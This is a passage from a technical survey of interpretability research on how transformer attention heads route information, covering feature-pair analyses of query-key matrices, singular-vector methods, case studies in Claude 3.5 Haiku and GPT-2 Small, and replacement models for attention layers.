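An analyst can describe any attention head in terms of addresses and payloads, because every head scores positions with one matrix and moves content with another. The address is whatever raises the score, and the payload is whatever gets moved. The claim that attention routes information is stronger because it predicts the results of interventions. Copying a pointer from one run into another should produce an answer that neither run would give on its own. Changing only one end of a match should redirect or break the lookup, while changing both ends should preserve it. The results of the lookback experiments match all these predictions, and those of the Qwen3-VL experiments match the first in detail.

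There is also evidence that a model reuses the same heads for different tasks. The heads that bind "star" to a panel also work for questions about colours or drawn objects, without a new search for heads, and they help track progress through a list. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* found that the altered prompts still used every head of the indirect-object circuit. The heads that carry "add one" in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* also contribute to ciphers and to addition in base 8.

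The strongest evidence against a single template comes from models that solve a similar task without the lookup. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on ABA and ABB patterns, with one example in each prompt. Three first-layer heads learned to identify the role of the example's last word, as in Llama-3-70B, but the models did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Llama-3-70B uses the role to determine where to attend, whereas these models use it to select between two candidate words that attention has already copied to the final position. The words occupy separate subspaces there, and later layers rotate one of them into the output subspace, depending on the rule.

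Li and Webb also swapped the average vectors for the two roles and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it switched in 5% of cases after training on two rules and in 95% after training on ten. The same signs of role representations appeared in networks made only of multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. Varied training data therefore seem to matter more than attention for learning such roles. The result is weaker evidence about lookup in long texts, because these prompts were short and had a fixed layout, so a network could learn a separate rule for each position.

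"Template" is accurate if it means a wiring pattern that recurs with different addresses and payloads, but not if it implies that induction heads themselves do most of the routing, since the symbolic induction heads are largely separate from them. It could also mean that routing circuits develop from induction heads during training, as some function-vector heads appear to do. The experiments on lookbacks and relay heads used fully trained models, so they cannot show whether their circuits developed this way.

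## Testing the memory reading on the attention matrices of large models

In the two-layer circuit, each weight memory is easy to read because the embeddings are fixed random vectors, each layer has one head, and every stored pair links two known tokens or positions. Large language models meet none of these conditions. By a late layer, the vector at a position sums the outputs of hundreds of components, and the token's own embedding may be a small part of it. Testing a QK matrix with pairs of token embeddings could therefore miss what the head responds to.

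| Condition in the derivation | What a large model has instead | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random embeddings | Trained vectors mixed with the output of many layers | Use learned features in place of tokens |
| One head per layer | Dozens of heads, which may share a function | Study heads in groups, or train simpler units to replace them |
| No normalisation | Rescaling before each layer reads the vector | Treat the scale as fixed for the text at hand |
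| A position vector added to each embedding | Rotary embeddings, in many models | Rotate the token vectors before applying the matrix |

Normalisation and rotary embeddings are fairly easy to handle, though the results may then hold only for one text or one distance between tokens. Finding the right features and separating the contributions of different heads are much harder.

### Features in place of tokens

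A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for some property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each residual vector from a few directions in a very large dictionary. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $g_i(q)$ is its strength at position $q$, then

$$x_q = \sum_i g_i(q)\, f_i + b + e_q$$

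where $b$ is a constant vector and $e_q$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Writing both vectors in an attention score this way gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} g_i(q)\, g_j(k)\; f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

The number $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ corresponds to the coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ in a weight memory, with features in place of tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses these numbers to identify "query specialists", which direct most of their attention to a few features, and "key hubs", which receive attention from several.

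In notes from July 2025, Anthropic restated the induction circuit in these terms. A previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), meaning X was present one token back. The induction head's QK matrix links X in the query to prev(X) in the key, and its OV matrix turns X into say(X), which promotes a token with that feature. In a small model, token embeddings roughly stand in for X and unembedding vectors for say(X), which is why Elhage and colleagues could detect copying from tables of tokens.

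Like the outer-product form, this expansion holds for any matrix. The memory reading is therefore testable only if we add the claims that a few meaningful feature pairs supply most of the score and that changing those features changes where the head attends.

### Why Haiku attends to "Sally"

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tested both claims on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers identified the heads that carry "Sally" to the last position and ranked the feature pairs that contribute to those heads' attention scores. The heads seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles.

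To test this, they changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the QK matrices of the chosen heads. With the features suppressed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, so the prediction depended on them. But the intervention covered about 3–10% of the model's heads, so it is weak evidence about any single matrix. Other heads seem to compensate for the change, since changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect when the attention of the others was frozen.

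The earlier step also fits the circuit. A small set of heads reads an "Aunt" feature at the first "Aunt" and writes "last token was Aunt" at "Sally". But these heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. The previous-token head of Bietti and colleagues instead matches neighbouring positions. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, so the example does not test the first of the circuit's three memories.

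In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", one score combines two stored links. At the second "Mary", the query contains "Mary" and "name of aunt or uncle". The key at "Sue" contains "token after Mary" and "name of aunt or uncle". "Mary" interacts with "token after Mary", and the two aunt features interact with each other, but the cross terms are weak. This pattern requires at least two outer products. In a single outer product with entries $a_1 b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 b_2 = 1$, the cross terms $a_1 b_2$ and $a_2 b_1$ multiply to 1, so they cannot both be weak.

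With this method, the researchers also found a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, the pair banana–yellow raises the scores of a group of heads that leads to "Yes" and lowers those of a group that leads to "No". The pair banana–red does the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. The same two groups of heads also help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

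These lists explain a score, but the softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the score of another name. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

### Finding the directions for a chosen property

An autoencoder's features may not be the ones a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders and work with the head's own queries and keys:

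1. For many texts, they record the query $q$, a key $k^+$ that matches it on a chosen property, and a key $k^-$ that does not. Other properties should be the same in both keys, or at least vary in the same way.
2. They average the outer products for each kind of key and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\top}\big]$$

3. They split $\Delta C$ into singular vectors. The number of large singular values gives the number of dimensions the property occupies, and the vectors give its directions in the queries and keys.

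Suppose the property is a sign $z$ that is 1 or −1 equally often, with $q = za + r$, $k^+ = zb + s$ and $k^- = -zb + s$. If $r$ and $s$ do not depend on $z$, the two averages are $ab^\top + \mathbb{E}[rs^\top]$ and $-ab^\top + \mathbb{E}[rs^\top]$. Their difference is $2ab^\top$, a single outer product. Each average has the form of Kohonen's correlation memory, but the researchers compute it from the head's activity, not from its weights.

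A large $\Delta C$ does not prove that the head uses the property. In the example, a match raises the dot product of query and key by $2a^\top b$ on average, which is zero if $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal. Lee and colleagues therefore also swap the relevant coordinates between two keys and check whether attention moves.

They first tried the method on small heads trained to find one item among 16 using two hidden labels. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both labels. In smaller heads, the labels shared directions and the method could no longer separate them.

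Some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up a single dimension. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, and moved far more of it than swaps in a random space of the same size. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use other information.

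The second case was binding. Each prompt placed nine objects in nine boxes and included a question about where one of them was. An object's order in the list took up two or three dimensions, and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved some attention to the wrong box, swapping both moved most of it, and random swaps did almost nothing. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find those directions. These results support the positional and lexical pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues inferred from whole-vector patching.

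The number of dimensions did not seem to depend on how many objects the researchers used, so the head probably compares objects in a small shared space instead of storing a separate pair for each. The experiments could have failed by needing most of the head's dimensions or by working no better than random swaps. But the method finds only properties that someone has thought to test, and the properties found here left part of the attention scores unexplained.

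### Directions chosen by the matrix

A QK matrix also has directions of its own. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top$$

where the $u_r$ are orthogonal to one another, as are the $v_r$. This is a sum of outer products with a particular advantage: the matrix determines the vectors, so an analyst cannot choose them to suit a hypothesis. ACC++, the method by which Franco and colleagues trace attention on single prompts, uses these directions as candidate channels between components.

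Every matrix has singular vectors, and nothing guarantees that they mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove that they should in a simple case. Suppose a head must attend whenever the query contains feature $x_1$ and the key contains feature $y_1$, and ignore everything else. After training, its QK matrix is a single outer product of the vectors

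$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^\top)^{-1} y_1$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are all the features that can occur in the query and the key. If the features point equally in all directions, $u_1$ and $v_1$ line up exactly with $x_1$ and $y_1$. If they form a basis, $u_1$ is orthogonal to every query feature except $x_1$. This is the same correction that removed the cross-talk between France and Japan in the two-country example.

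When a head has several pairs to learn, alignment also requires the features to be nearly orthogonal. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, training separated the 40 features that the head needed, and all of them lined up with singular vectors. The theory predicts that if features align with singular vectors in real models, only a few terms in the decomposition should contribute much to a given score. A head whose inputs were unrelated to its singular vectors would spread the score over many terms. The three researchers found the predicted pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. This does not prove alignment, because a few very large directions in the residual stream could also produce the pattern.

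ACC++ removes contributions until attention falls below a threshold, so it always finds some explanation, and the informative result is the explanation's length. On the sentences about Mary and John, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 154, compared with 639.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the contexts where it was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judge accepted the description significantly more often for contexts where the signal was strong than for random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

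The descriptions show that one head can rely on different links for the same task. When the correct name is the second of the two, as in "Jack and Kelly", a name-mover head in GPT-2 Small attends to a signal from four earlier heads that marks the name as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the same head relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

The capacity theorems allow a matrix of rank 64 to store thousands of arbitrary associations, but it has only 64 pairs of singular directions, so it could not give each association its own. Most ACC++ signals lie along a single direction, so the heads seem, at least on these tasks, to use a few well-separated associations rather than a densely packed memory.

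### What heads do on ordinary text

All these experiments use prompts written for a particular task. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present *HeadVis*, a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text and which feature pairs produce a given attention score. They conclude from earlier work and four case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

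Induction is the clearest case. Induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a middle-layer head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The strongest feature pair links an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV matrix then maps "current token is a line break" to "say a line break", exactly as in literal induction, so only the QK match is loose. Other heads match translations, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

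This supports the memory reading, because the circuit keeps its form and only the entries in the QK table change. It also fits the looser circuit that Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022.

A second head was already known from research on how the model tracks line length. On ordinary text, it attends between line breaks, between the pieces of a long word, and from "776" to "1" in a year such as 1776. These three unrelated behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The feature pairs for individual years suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986, which shows that a table of feature pairs can look right on every example checked and still give the wrong rule.

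The third head showed the opposite pattern. Earlier work had found that it selects the right answer to multiple-choice questions by matching an "about to answer" feature with a "correct answer" feature. On other text, such as dialogue or sentiment classification, it matches different features, but each time it finds content the model has marked as relevant. The "correct answer" feature and other marks of relevance are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, and the head's key matrix moves them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

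The fourth case is the best test of a named set of pairs. The researchers suspected that a head avoids attending from a place to others that belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. From the country, the head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It did so because its weights gave a country's query vector an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of the country's own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a cosine of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

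Even this result did not fully explain the head's behaviour on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. This is K-composition, as in an induction circuit, and it could not have been found from the tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median of 0.27. Many of the head's other examples remain unexplained.

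### Splitting heads into simpler units

If one head can have several functions, a function may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. To look for it, they train a replacement model that reproduces an attention layer's output using many simple units, only a few of which are active at a time.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, compared two such replacements for layers of an 18-layer transformer. Units in one could combine the attention weights of several heads, while units in the other could each use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy, and its units were harder to interpret. The restriction should have made little difference if every function belonged to one head.

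He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and let the replacement learn its own attention weights. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, each of which writes in a single direction. One unit performs induction only for the word "you". Its query detects the current token, such as "thank", and its key detects an earlier "you" that followed the same token. Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit, and about a quarter of all units draw on several heads.

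Luger and colleagues nevertheless say that there is no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. Their stricter standard requires a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" unit does not qualify, since both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. The replacement models are good evidence that heads share work, but weaker evidence that a head cannot be interpreted by itself.

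The number of units also depends on the method. Copying is one rule that applies to every token, but a method whose units each have a single output direction must split it into separate units, such as induction for "you" and induction for last names. Luger and colleagues argue that such behaviours may be better understood whole.

Attempts to simplify the QK side have gone less well. When He and colleagues gave the units fewer query and key dimensions, performance dropped, so they kept the original number and let groups of units share the same matrices. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature, but could not reproduce the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features, some of which matched surnames or syllables, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. This counts against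 describing a head with a short list of outer products, though the results are preliminary and the training set-up may be partly responsible.

In the 2026 version of their work, He and colleagues also report induction units that match characters within tokens. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the same group has since combined such units with replacements for the feed-forward layers in Qwen3-1.7B.

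Two other approaches avoid a separate replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into single outer products, so the QK matrix becomes a sum over pairs of them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that one such pair, spread across several heads, accounts for attention to the previous token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further until it uses far fewer attention connections, without raising its loss. The resulting circuits are much smaller, but they belong to the altered model, and the original may have worked differently.

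### Rules read from the weights

The strictest test of a table of feature pairs is whether it predicts a head's behavior on text that wasn't used to build the table. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, ran such a test on every head of GPT-2 Small. They trained autoencoders on each head's output, then tried to predict when an output feature would be active.

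Each rule combines two numbers from the weights, which measure how strongly a query feature attends to a key feature and how much the key feature promotes an output feature. If both are positive, the rule predicts that the output feature is active whenever the key feature appears before the query feature. For instance, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" should activate a feature that promotes "English". These rules are the skip-trigrams of one-layer models, with features in place of tokens.

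About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well. The predictions were worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Ranking the rules by their weights alone worked fairly well. Ranking them using a small amount of text found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false alarms. The test was easier than ordinary use because it compared the 100 strongest examples of each feature with 100 random ones where the feature was inactive, leaving out weak and borderline cases.

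The weights also predicted exceptions that someone reading examples would probably miss. One output feature activates at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors in the first-layer weights. To test these, they added the corresponding words to real text and found that the output feature weakened further with each copy.

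Links read from the weights predict some behaviour on new text, so the memory reading does more than redescribe the matrix. But the theory supplies only the form of these rules, and researchers still have to discover which features a head links. Much of the form also predates the theory, since Elhage and colleagues described skip-trigrams and K-composition in 2021. Researchers have not comparably tested the claims more specific to weight memories, such as how many pairs a matrix can hold and how their strengths reflect the training data. None of these studies counts the associations in a large model's head or checks whether recall fails near the predicted limit.
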